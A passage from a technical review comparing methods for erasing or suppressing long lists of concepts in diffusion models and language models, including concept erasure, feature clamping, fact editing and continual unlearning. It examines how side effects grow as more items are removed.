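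The damage to objects may also accelerate as more are erased. The unedited model averaged 97.4% on all 130 objects, so the first ten erasures appear to have lowered MACE's average by about 4.5 points and the next ten by 13. However, the second drop may be larger only because the second ten objects were closer to the retained ones. Tu and colleagues give no results for celebrities alone, so an interaction term between the two domains can't be calculated.

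COCO scores do not reflect most of this damage. MACE lost a third of the retained objects between the shortest and longest lists in the table, while its FID improved slightly.

These results also suggest that the collapse in Liu and colleagues' test wasn't inevitable. MACE erased 20 objects in both tests, but it preserved 80% of the other objects in this test and 15% in theirs. The tests used different concepts, classifiers and settings, and together these differences evidently matter more than the length of the list.

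On the full list of 64, MACE preserved 78.5% of retained celebrities and 50.6% of retained objects, compared with 83.4% and 65.0% for SuPLoRA.

### Protecting the parent category

Tu and colleagues also found that erasing many members of a category makes the model worse at drawing the category in general. As they erased more celebrities, Stable Diffusion got worse at drawing an ordinary person. Celebrities look different from one another but share the features of a person, and suppressing enough celebrities starts to suppress those features too.

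SuPLoRA tries to prevent this with one adapter for each group of related concepts:

1. Cluster the targets by the similarity of their embeddings and ask a language model to name each group's parent. For jays, macaws and bald eagles, the parent is "bird".
2. Find the main directions in the embeddings of descriptions of the parent.
3. Write the group's change to a weight matrix as AB, where B reads the input and A writes the output. Fix B so that it reads only directions orthogonal to the parent's, and train only A.
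4. Merge the groups' adapters by least squares, as MACE does.

If p is an embedding within the parent's main directions, then Bp = 0, so ABp = 0 whatever A learns. For example, suppose "bird" is (1, 0) and "macaw" is (0.6, 0.8). B keeps only the second coordinate, so the adapter's input is 0 for "bird" and 0.8 for "macaw". The adapter can therefore act on "macaw" only through the part of its embedding that distinguishes it from "bird".

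This protects each parent only from its own group's adapter. The celebrity adapter can still affect "bird", and the final merge is approximate, so it can disturb the parents again.

The evidence that the choice of directions matters is also weak. The CLIP score for parent categories was 25.19 with an ordinary adapter, 26.08 with B fixed at random values, and 26.21 with B fixed at the chosen directions. Random values do nearly as well, probably because B uses only five directions out of 768, and five random directions are almost orthogonal to any given parent.

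Grouping the targets cut the adapters' storage from 28.5 MB to 7.1 MB but barely affected preservation (72.9% with groups and 72.5% without). Grouping also depends on the targets having parents in common, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that suppression may be less effective when they don't.

### Using only the modules that a prompt needs

A long blocklist does less harm if most of its entries stay inactive. CPE (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*) and DyME both work this way, but they differ in how they choose which entries to activate.

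CPE adds small nonlinear gates to the cross-attention layers. Each gate is trained to apply a change when the prompt contains its target concept and to block it otherwise. A linear edit can't make this distinction for concepts similar to the target. One part of the training penalises any change to the output for other concepts. Another part alternates between learning embeddings that bring the target back and training the gate to erase those as well. The CPE project page shows examples with 100 artistic styles erased at once.

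DyME instead selects the relevant adapters before it generates the picture. At each denoising step, it makes one prediction with each selected adapter and averages the predictions.

The selected adapters can still interfere with one another. Liu and colleagues found that adapters for similar concepts changed the cross-attention output in similar directions. They therefore add two penalties during training. One compares the changes that pairs of adapters make on actual prompts, and the other compares their weights, so that it doesn't depend on the prompts used in training. (As printed, the first formula rewards changes in opposite directions rather than perpendicular ones, and the second has the wrong sign, so the code presumably differs.)

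To test this, they put several erased CIFAR-100 categories in one prompt and counted images that still showed at least one:

| Erased concepts in the prompt | Unedited model | DyME without the penalties | DyME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.5% | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 47.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 67.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 58.5% | 6.0% |

The penalties make a large difference. DyME's overall score still falls from 82 to 40 as the number of concepts rises from two to five, mostly because the unedited model often fails to draw five things at once. It succeeded in only 25.5% of the preservation tests.

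DyME does worse when one phrase covers many characters. Liu and colleagues built a second benchmark of 300 characters from 73 series and 27 brands, with up to 62 characters per brand. After a whole brand was erased, its characters still appeared in 6.5% of images for the smallest brands, 24.5% for medium brands and 51.0% for the largest. Averaging the adapters may be part of the problem, because when 62 are active, each has only 1/62 of the weight and the other 61 are trained to remove different characters.

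DyME's preservation scores also need some caution. They are identical to the unedited model's in every test because Liu and colleagues assume that the adapters stay off whenever a prompt contains no target. Targets are easy to identify in their prompts, which follow the pattern "a photo of the beaver", but a user might describe Mickey Mouse without naming him.

### What selective modules cost

CPE's gates run on every prompt, and Seo and colleagues write that the computation such methods need at inference grows with the number of erased concepts. DyME's computation grows with the number of listed concepts in the prompt. With five active adapters, the model makes five predictions at each step instead of one, and the largest brand would need 62.

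More precise control can require further computation. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025) applies its gates to the image's internal representation instead of the prompt's, so it can remove a target from one region and leave the rest of the picture alone. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) runs the model twice at each denoising step, first to find the regions that still respond to the target and then to reduce their attention to it. If G is a region's total attention to the target's tokens, the second pass multiplies its attention to each of those tokens by 1 − G. A region with G = 0.8 therefore keeps a fifth of that attention, while a region with G = 0 is unaffected.

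Anyone with a copy of the model can also detach these modules. Seo and colleagues point out that nonlinear ones such as CPE's can't be merged into the weights to prevent this, and DyME has to keep its adapters separate to switch them on and off.

### An early attempt at a thousand edits

In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) aimed to edit a thousand concepts. They wrote that UCE's image quality dropped sharply beyond 100 edits. Their method, EMCID, edits the text encoder and leaves the image generator unchanged.

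For each concept separately, EMCID first searches for a small offset to the encoder's internal activation that makes the source prompt behave like its replacement in the final text embedding and in the image model's noise predictions. It then computes one least-squares edit that produces all these offsets together while preserving the encoder's responses to a large set of ordinary captions. It repeats that calculation over several layers, from shallow to deep.

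The calculation has the same form as UCE's, but the method has more capacity for edits. The matrices it edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder take 3,072 inputs, four times as many as a cross-attention matrix, and spreading the edit over several layers adds further capacity.

Xiong and colleagues report successful editing of up to 1,000 concepts, though their new benchmark covers at most 300. The benchmark's main task is also easier than erasure in one respect. It redirects each ImageNet category to one of its five nearest neighbours among the unused categories, so the edits can be small and each category has its own replacement. Mapping 300 unrelated names to "a person" would be harder. Anyone with a copy of the edited model could also undo the edits by restoring Stable Diffusion 1.4's original text encoder, which is public.

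Damage to neighbouring concepts remained a problem in later work on large-scale editing. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Towards Robust and Scalable Knowledge Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write that existing methods often unintentionally alter named entities, and that frequent updates make this worse.

### Treating each concept as a distribution

Seo and colleagues designed ETC for blocklists of thousands of concepts. Choosing which other concepts to protect (the retain set) is hard at that scale, so ETC instead learns the boundary of each target concept.

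The embedding of a name changes with the sentence around it. To capture this variation, Seo and colleagues insert each name into 2,582 sentence templates and reduce the resulting embeddings to their 32 main directions. They fit to the results a mixture of four Student's t-distributions, which resemble normal distributions but allow more extreme values. ETC learns to change embeddings in the central 90% of this mixture and to leave those outside it unchanged. It also learns to leave random noise unchanged, which helps protect everything else.

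The 90% boundary is a compromise between erasing the target celebrities and preserving the retained ones. In tests on 50 celebrities, moving it to 70% left 2.3% of the targets recognisable, compared with 0.24% at 90%. Moving it to 99.9% cut recognition of retained celebrities from 89.4% to 82.5%. The shape of the distribution also matters, since normal distributions left 9.0% of the targets recognisable.

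ETC also chooses replacements automatically. It takes the concept most similar to the target from a pool of permitted concepts, as long as their cosine similarity is at most 0.3. It then adds that concept's two nearest neighbours and checks how much the three vary, because a very broad mixture could produce poor images. If they vary too much, it tries the next candidate.

The method then finds the affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) that brings the target's distribution as close as possible to the combined distribution of the three replacements. An affine map can't split one cluster into three, so the result tends to fall between the replacements. In one example, Chris Evans becomes a new face between Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth.

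This preserved other celebrities better than generic replacements such as "a person" did (89.4% compared with 86.5%), which fits the evidence that shared replacements cause damage. A single replacement did as well as three, at 89.6%. The method uses three to avoid turning one real person into another.

### A routed module that resists removal

One nonlinear module carries out all the erasures. It contains eight small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses six of them for each text embedding. The module adds their combined correction to the embedding before the image model uses it.

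Routing is meant to help with mixed lists, since different experts can specialise in people, styles or characters. Seo and colleagues found that each domain used some experts more than others, but none dominated. They compared designs of equal size on the 50-celebrity test:

| Module | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.89% | 88.12% |
| Ordinary nonlinear network | 5.73% | 89.08% |
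| Gated network | 0.48% | 88.76% |
| Gated experts with a router | 0.24% | 89.37% |

Gating accounts for most of the improvement, and the router adds little. But the test covers only celebrities, so it can't show whether the router helps when a list mixes domains.

To discourage users from deleting the module, Seo and colleagues damage the weights that process text embeddings, then train the module to compensate. Without the module, the model produces recognisable images of only 7% of the retained celebrities. This could protect a model whose original weights have never been public, but it does little for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because anyone can download the undamaged version.

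### The 2,072-concept test

The largest test erased 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. Automatic scores are unreliable for styles and characters, so Seo and colleagues recruited 203 people, who gave 8,120 responses. Each person saw an image from the original model beside one from an edited model and judged whether the edited image still showed the concept and whether its quality had dropped. The raters didn't know which concepts were targets.

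The rival methods included SAFREE, which adjusts prompt embeddings without training. In each pair below, the first number is the share of images in which raters still saw the erased concepts, and the second is the share in which they still saw the retained ones. "HM" is the harmonic mean of erasure and preservation.

| Method | Celebrities | HM | Styles | HM | Characters | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
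| SAFREE | 87.9% / 90.1% | 0.214 | 83.1% / 86.6% | 0.283 | 84.6% / 84.3% | 0.261 |
| SPEED | 21.6% / 21.7% | 0.340 | 14.3% / 19.4% | 0.316 | 9.8% / 12.7% | 0.222 |
| UCE | 20.0% / 27.8% | 0.413 | 25.4% / 24.0% | 0.363 | 20.7% / 14.0% | 0.238 |
| MACE | 39.6% / 46.8% | 0.527 | 31.0% / 31.7% | 0.434 | 16.2% / 16.2% | 0.272 |
| CPE | 16.4% / 54.4% | 0.659 | 22.4% / 60.0% | 0.677 | 11.5% / 43.0% | 0.579 |
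| ETC | 9.9% / 68.8% | 0.780 | 13.0% / 71.9% | 0.787 | 13.0% / 71.9% | 0.787 |

SPEED, UCE and MACE were suppressing other concepts almost as much as their targets. SPEED, for example, suppressed retained celebrities as much as erased ones. This is partly obscured in the harmonic mean, because suppressing a random half of all concepts would score 0.5, only slightly below MACE's 0.527 for celebrities.

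CPE and ETC remained selective. Raters saw retained celebrities more often than erased ones, by 38 percentage points with CPE and 59 with ETC. ETC also preserved the quality of 94% of its images of retained celebrities, compared with 67% for CPE.

The gap between ETC and the linear methods is too large to be noise. If the responses were spread evenly, each percentage would be based on about 225 of them, with a standard error of around 2 to 3 points. But Seo and colleagues chose the settings for the rival methods, most of which were designed for much shorter lists, and those methods might have done better with other settings. ETC's figures for styles and characters are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

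The drop from the classifier scores on 50 celebrities to these results doesn't show how much a longer list reduces selectivity, because the two tests measured different things. The harmonic means fell from 0.836 to 0.340 for SPEED, from 0.903 to 0.527 for MACE, from 0.936 to 0.659 for CPE and from 0.943 to 0.780 for ETC. The classifier counted a retained celebrity as preserved only if that name was its first choice with at least 90% confidence, while the human raters compared each image with the original. The retained celebrities and the prompts also differed. The longer list must still account for some of the drop, since methods that were clearly selective on 50 names were hardly selective on 2,072.

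### A newer model and 515 concepts

Seo and colleagues also erased 250 celebrities, 151 styles and 114 characters from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. UCE, MACE and CPE rely on cross-attention layers that this model doesn't have, so the comparison includes only SPEED and SAFREE. This time, 153 people gave 6,120 responses. The harmonic means were:

| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
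| SAFREE | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.109 |
| SPEED | 0.502 | 0.319 | 0.441 |
| ETC | 0.748 | 0.616 | 0.777 |

ETC's score for styles should probably be about 0.73, because raters still saw 28.1% of the erased styles and 74.0% of the retained ones. Several other figures in the published results repeat exactly across columns, so small differences are weak evidence.

SAFREE again erased almost nothing. SPEED again failed to separate the two groups of celebrities, and raters saw 42.5% of both. They judged that only 19% of its celebrity images had kept their quality. ETC was far more selective, but it also weakened some of the concepts it should have kept. Raters saw retained concepts in 69% to 74% of its images, compared with 92% to 96% for SAFREE, which barely changes the model.

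## Suppressing long lists in language models

Steering experiments rarely combine more than five behaviours, so the best evidence on longer lists comes from other ways of removing things from a language model. Researchers have clamped up to 50 internal features at once, edited thousands of facts in a model, and retrained models to forget hundreds of texts. Clamping acts on activations during generation, as steering does, while editing and retraining change the weights permanently.

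### Clamping many features at once

A developer can suppress a subject by choosing sparse-autoencoder features that respond to it and overriding their values whenever they are active. Most features are zero at any given token, whereas an ordinary steering vector acts on every token.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, keeping only those the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. They discarded sparse autoencoder features that were often active on Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on text about bioweapons.

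Setting a feature to zero is the closest equivalent of directional ablation, and it had no noticeable effect. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, zeroing a feature for natural selection and adaptation left Gemma-2B's probability of giving the right answer above 0.99. The answer changed only when the feature was clamped to around −20, nearly twice the magnitude of its highest natural value of about 11. Effective clamping is therefore closer to conditional steering with a long vector than to ablation.

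*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar failure with four features. Setting all four to zero during generation left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, whereas fine-tuning the model with the same features held at zero cut it to 0%. The paper attributes the failure to redundant pathways, which let the behaviour continue after a few directions are removed.

Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features together in Gemma-2-2B. Ten features gave the best trade-off, adding less error on ordinary web text than 20 or 50. The number of features made no clear difference on unrelated questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Compared with RMU, a method that retrains three layers, clamping harmed answers to those questions more and predictions of web text less at similar levels of forgetting.

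Three feature counts are too few to show whether the damage grows in proportion to the number of features or faster. The features added after the first ten also ranked lower, so the extra damage may come from poorer features rather than from interactions between them. All 50 features concern biology, so they resemble one detailed blocklist entry more than 50 separate ones. By the earlier k/d estimate, projecting out 50 directions would remove only about 2% of an isotropic activation in this model. Negative clamping can do far more harm because it adds large vectors.

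Farrell and colleagues also kept each feature as a trigger but pushed the activation in a random direction instead of the feature's own. This worked much less well in Gemma-2-2B and about equally well in the older Gemma-2B. The features in Gemma-2B may therefore have served mainly to detect biology questions, with almost any large push enough to disrupt the answer. If so, a long list could damage any text that sets off several triggers, even if their directions are unrelated.

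Later work has improved the method but hasn't measured how its side effects grow. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports keeping more harmless knowledge than both Farrell and colleagues' method and RMU. *AbsTopK* (2025) limits side effects in advance by scoring each method on the most forgetting it achieves while accuracy on selected MMLU questions stays above 99%.

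### Rewriting thousands of facts

Fact editors treat part of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The key k is the activation at the last token of a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and a weight matrix W maps k to a value that contains facts about the subject. The editor finds a value v that makes the model give a new answer, then changes W so that it maps k to v.

MEMIT, a method from 2023, edits thousands of facts in one batch. Its least-squares calculation has the same form as the one UCE uses for image models. It fits the new values while preserving the outputs for a large sample of existing keys. Like steering, each edit adds a direction to the activation, but only to the extent that the current key matches the edited one. Each edit also replaces one answer with another, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model would avoid the subject.

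*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared batch and sequential editing in Llama-3-8B. MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 sequential edits, with sharp falls in editing success and in the model's ability to classify sentiment. Batch editing still worked with 10,000 facts. The weights can therefore hold that many edits, and the failure comes from calculating them separately.

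This comparison rules out number alone as the cause, but it doesn't give an interaction term, because a batch solution isn't the sum of separate edits. The batch solution corrects for overlap between keys, much as joint projection does for directions. Liu, Liu and colleagues also derive a sequential update that matches the batch solution after every edit, apart from rounding errors. The update stores a running sum of key products, so the operator doesn't need to keep every old key.

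### Why repeated edits break a model

The simplest sequential method calculates edit t as

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where rₜ is the gap between the wanted value and the current one, and the columns of K₀ are the keys to preserve. If that gap has an upper limit, so does the size of each edit, and the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits.

Other methods protect earlier edits by adding the products of their keys to the matrix that is inverted. This sum grows with the number of edits t, so the maximum size of edit t shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the limit on the total size of the edits grows roughly as log t. When all t edits are computed in one batch, their summed contributions grow with t while the inverse shrinks as 1/t, so the limit on the total stays constant.

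| Edits | Limit if each edit ignores earlier ones | Limit if each edit protects earlier ones | Limit for the batch solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | constant |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 8.2 | constant |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.8 | constant |

These limits are in units of the largest possible first edit. That size differs between methods, so only the growth down each column is meaningful. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) measured actual growth in GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, where the norm of one weight matrix rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 unprotected edits.

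Slow logarithmic growth alone can't explain AlphaEdit's early failure. *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts every edit to directions that the preserved keys don't use, as SPEED does for image models. It also protects earlier edits, so in theory neither preserved nor previously edited facts should change. But Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the preserved keys typically span the whole space, leaving no such directions. AlphaEdit therefore treats weakly used directions as unused, and every edit slightly disturbs the preserved facts. Over 2,000 edits, this disturbance was often larger than in methods without the restriction.

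BetaEdit adds a penalty on the leakage and periodically updates the protected space to include edited facts. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded when Liu, Liu and Li made them one at a time. All three methods protected earlier edits.

| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
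| Llama-3-8B | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

BetaEdit declined gradually, while AlphaEdit went from near-perfect success to complete failure in Llama. With BetaEdit, Llama's MMLU score was 59.0 after 5,000 edits and 57.4 after 10,000. When either of BetaEdit's two additions was removed, the score fell to 10.0 by 5,000 edits.

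The strongest sign that the edits interact comes from changing where they attach. Liu, Liu and Li usually take the key from the subject, which differs from fact to fact. They also tried the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", which makes the keys overlap. In Llama, success with subject keys was 96.8% after 300 edits and 95.6% after 2,000, while success with last-token keys fell from 54.7% to zero. The number of edits was the same for both, so overlap probably caused much of the difference, although last-token edits may also work less well individually.

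*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the main directions of the model's activations drift rapidly as edits accumulate, so earlier edits can make later ones more harmful. Predicting the total damage by adding up the damage from each edit assumes that these directions stay fixed.

Wu and colleagues observe that fact edits have no common replacement, whereas an image editor may redirect every celebrity to "a person". Fact edits therefore avoid one problem that affects image models, but a blocklist that redirects every entry to the same refusal would reintroduce that problem.

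### Why edit counts are hard to compare

The number of edits a model can withstand depends on batch size. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made up to 10,000 edits in batches of 100. This required up to 100 sequential updates, each calculated jointly for 100 facts, whereas the BetaEdit tests used 10,000 separate updates.

AlphaEdit succeeded on at least 97% of facts in four models after 2,000 edits, but on only 48% or 49% after 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so random guessing would score about 50%. After 10,000 edits, the success rate rose again to 98% for GPT-J and 69% for Llama-3-8B. More edits are unlikely to repair a broken model, so an evaluation fault seems a more likely explanation. Suresh and Hariharan leave that possibility open for GPT-J.

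Their tests of general ability are easier to interpret. Over 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell steadily from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its reading-comprehension score started above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports an earlier collapse. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related methods fell to near zero on standard language tasks, typically within 4,000 edits, while the paper's own method kept scores on most tasks stable through 20,877 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that the RLEdit method largely preserves general abilities over long sequences of edits, but RLEdit scored zero by 5,000 edits in the BetaEdit tests. Batch size may explain this disagreement too, since RLEdit's developers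 make more than one edit at a time.

### Forgetting one request after another

Unlearning retrains a model so that it can no longer reproduce particular texts or facts. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable. NPO (negative preference optimisation) does the same but makes smaller updates as forgetting progresses. The task vector method, which most resembles steering, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted text, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model.

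MUSE, a 2024 benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books, introduced separate tests for larger forget sets (scalability) and successive requests (sustainability). *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used MUSE's four successive sets of news articles. It combined gradient ascent and NPO with training on text to retain, but the model's score on retained text still fell to zero by the third or fourth set.

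Successive unlearning requests harm a model in two ways. Each request does some damage of its own, and this accumulates. Earlier requests can also make the model partly forget similar text that later requests target, so the usual training strength is then too high. For a task vector, the training signal for the correct token is proportional to 1 − π, where π is that token's probability. If earlier requests cut π from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal nearly doubles.

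To separate these causes, Wuerkaixi and colleagues used NPO to remove five sets of fictional authors in sequence, then removed each set separately from the original model to the same level of forgetting. Sequential removal did more damage, and the gap grew as removal requests accumulated. This comparison comes close to measuring an interaction, because the separate losses can be added to predict the combined loss. In another test with matched forgetting, removing all the sets jointly caused only a mild decline as the number of sets increased.

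In the paper's main results with NPO, the model's utility score started at 0.52 and fell by 0.04, 0.04, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.12 over the five requests. The score is a harmonic mean of several measures, so a sharp fall in one of them may exaggerate how much the decline accelerated. The paper's method, ALKN, weakens training on partly forgotten text and steers the updates for different requests toward different weights. With ALKN, the score ended at 0.45, compared with 0.18 for NPO.

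Removal requests interfered with each other more when the texts were similar. In a test that alternated news articles with Harry Potter books, removing a book after a set of articles damaged the model less than removing two books in a row.

### Keeping new requests away from old ones

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tested whether separating unlearning requests reduces the damage in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. Their method, COP, records the main directions of each layer's inputs on text the model has already forgotten. It then removes those directions from later weight updates, so new requests barely change how the layer responds to that text.

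The table shows how much utility Llama-3.2-3B lost over five requests, from a starting score of 0.667. The proportional prediction assumes that every request lowers utility by the same amount as the first. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and refusal training teaches the model to decline to answer.

| Method | Loss after one request | Proportional prediction for five | Actual loss after five | Actual loss with COP |
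|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.026 | 0.130 | 0.443 | 0.101 |
| NPO | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.211 | 0.096 |
| SimNPO | 0.054 | 0.270 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| Refusal training | 0.033 | 0.165 | 0.611 | 0.190 |

Without COP, three of the four methods lost more than three times as much as a proportional prediction, while the fourth, SimNPO, lost less than half the predicted amount. Refusal training did worst, perhaps because every request trained the model to give the same answer, so it began to refuse in general. Refusal training didn't collapse in a second test with real people, so a shared answer isn't always so harmful.

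COP reduced the loss with every method, but partly by weakening the unlearning. With gradient ascent, the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones was 0.38 with COP and 0.07 without it. SimNPO is a fairer comparison because the overlap was similar with and without COP (0.38 and 0.36). COP still cut the loss there from 0.113 to 0.067, though this result comes from a single run.

The protection also uses up the directions available for later changes. Each request can reserve up to 256 directions per layer, so 12 requests could reserve every direction in a layer with 3,072 inputs. Belieni and colleagues tested only five requests.

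ALKN did very badly in these experiments, ending with a utility of 0.04 after five requests. Its developers had reported only a small loss, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the model and settings.

### Hundreds of requests

The survey *SoK* (2025) says the utility loss per request is often much greater than 3%. Even a steady 3% loss would compound to leave only 54% of the original utility after 20 requests.

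Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested up to 300 requests involving synthetic personal, copyrighted and harmful text. Their retention score is 1 if the model performs as well on retained text as a reference model that never saw the forgotten text. Their own method, FIT, skips repeated material, chooses a gentler or stronger unlearning method for each request, and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers. The results for Llama-3-8B include GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems:

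| Method | Retention, 60 requests | Retention, 180 requests | Retention, 300 requests | MMLU after 300 | GSM8K after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

Gradient ascent had destroyed the model by 60 requests. In the larger Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent's retention score was still 0.68 after 60 requests but reached zero by 180. ALKN declined gradually in Llama, while FIT's retention score fell from 0.88 to 0.71 between 60 and 120 requests and then levelled off.

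With NPO, the model lost nearly all of the retained text but only about 8 points on MMLU. The retained text came from the same synthetic collection as the forgotten text, so this loss resembles the damage to closely related concepts in image models. General benchmarks can miss such damage.

These scores measure the running total, so they can't separate interaction from accumulation. When Xu and colleagues ran an ablation that stopped skipping material resembling earlier requests, FIT's final retention fell from 0.71 to 0.63. This suggests that repeated training on similar text explains some of the damage, but the larger fall, to 0.07, came from using one unlearning method for every request.

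Damage can also appear only after many unlearning requests. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. The best sequential method scored 76.7 on general questions about images after 20 requests and 48.0 after 100. The paper's merging method scored about 77 at both points. Its lead was 2.5 points after 50 requests and 28.8 after 100, so most of the sequential method's decline probably came after request 50.

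### Storing the list outside the weights

Some methods avoid repeated weight changes by storing each edit separately and retrieving it when a prompt seems relevant. In *UniEdit* (2025), two such methods, GRACE and SERAC, were the most robust as the number of edits grew. GRACE's performance hardly changed, but it rarely recognised reworded questions. SERAC, which trains its retrieval on examples, handled them much better.

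Unlearning has a similar trade-off between forgetting and utility. O³ leaves the original weights unchanged and activates an adapter when a detector classifies a prompt as related to text the model should forget. In Belieni and colleagues' test on fictional authors, Llama-3.2-3B's utility fell only from 0.667 to 0.639 over five unlearning requests, but the model still reproduced most of the text it was supposed to forget. In the test on real people, it forgot more, but utility fell from 0.497 to 0.062.

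## Why image models tolerate longer lists than steered language models

An image model can stay usable after the erasure of 100 celebrities, or even 2,072 mixed concepts, while two steering vectors can be enough to garble a language model's text. But the two sets of experiments differ in much more than the type of output:

| | Plain steering vectors | Concept erasures |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested together | Mostly two to five behaviours | Often 10 to 100 concepts, at most 2,072 |
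| Where they act | Activations at one or more layers | Usually the matrices or modules that process the prompt's embeddings |
| When they act | At every generated token | In proportion to how well the prompt matches an erased concept |
| What a typical test involves | All the behaviours in one answer | One listed concept per picture |
| Protection for everything else | Usually just a limit on strength | Usually a retain set, training or both |
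| What researchers measure | Trait ratings and coherence, sometimes exam scores | Recognition of erased and retained concepts, FID and CLIP scores |
| How failure looks | Weak or lopsided traits, then garbled text | Erased concepts return or related ones vanish, then noise |

### How often each intervention acts

The main structural difference is that a least-squares erasure has almost its full effect on the erased name and should barely affect anything else, while a plain steering vector acts at full strength on every token.

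*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tokens already fit the desired behaviour. Steering them changes the behaviour very little, but it still pushes activations away from those that occurred in training, and the displacement accumulates over the text.

Suppose, for illustration, that all the interventions have orthogonal directions of length one, and that each erasure acts at 5% of full strength on an unrelated prompt. Then N erasures change the output by 0.05√N, while k steering vectors at strength 1 change the activation by √k. With these invented numbers, 2,000 erasures produce a change of the same length as five steering vectors, about 2.24.

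If the directions all coincide and the errors have the same sign, the lengths are 0.05N for N erasures and k for k steering vectors, so only 100 erasures do as much damage as five steering vectors. A small error per erasure therefore allows a long list, but how long depends heavily on whether the errors reinforce one another.

### Testing the explanation

Results within image models fit this account. SPM preserved far more of the retained celebrities when it scaled each adapter by how well the prompt matched that adapter's concept. On the list of 2,072 concepts, nonlinear modules that can stay almost inactive on unrelated prompts remained selective, while linear edits did not. Linear edits also damaged results on ordinary captions after 100 sequential erasures, which shows that they affect unrelated prompts.

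Language models can also tolerate long lists when each entry acts only on matching inputs, as the batch edits of 10,000 facts showed. This is strong evidence that the difference between images and text isn't the main reason for the gap. But the same kind of edits failed when researchers made thousands of them one at a time, so acting only on matching inputs isn't enough to make a long list tolerable.

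If the explanation is right, gated steering should behave more like erasure, because each vector acts on only some tokens. With ten vectors that each acted on a tenth of the tokens, an average token would get one push instead of ten. Eshraghi and colleagues compared gates that were limited to steering the same share of tokens. Of these, two gates changed behaviour the most and preserved fluency best. One picks the tokens least aligned with the desired behaviour, and the other also considers how far recent tokens have fallen short. However, the study steered only one behaviour at a time.

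Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, ran a more direct test with two and three attributes. They added steering vectors at every layer and trained gates to set each vector's strength from the current activation. In two Llama models, they measured accuracy on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The predicted losses below multiply the loss from one attribute by the number of attributes:

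| Attributes steered | Accuracy, constant strength | Loss (predicted) | Accuracy, gated | Loss (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | – | 70.7% | – |
| One | 62.3% | 8.4 | 68.1% | 2.6 |
| Two | 41.6% | 29.1 (16.8) | 63.9% | 6.8 (5.2) |
| Three | 39.2% | 31.5 (25.2) | 61.2% | 9.5 (7.8) |

Two attributes lowered accuracy by 12 points more than predicted at constant strength, but by only 1.6 points more than predicted with gates. The third attribute seems to do little extra harm at constant strength, but accuracy was already approaching the roughly 31% expected from random guessing.

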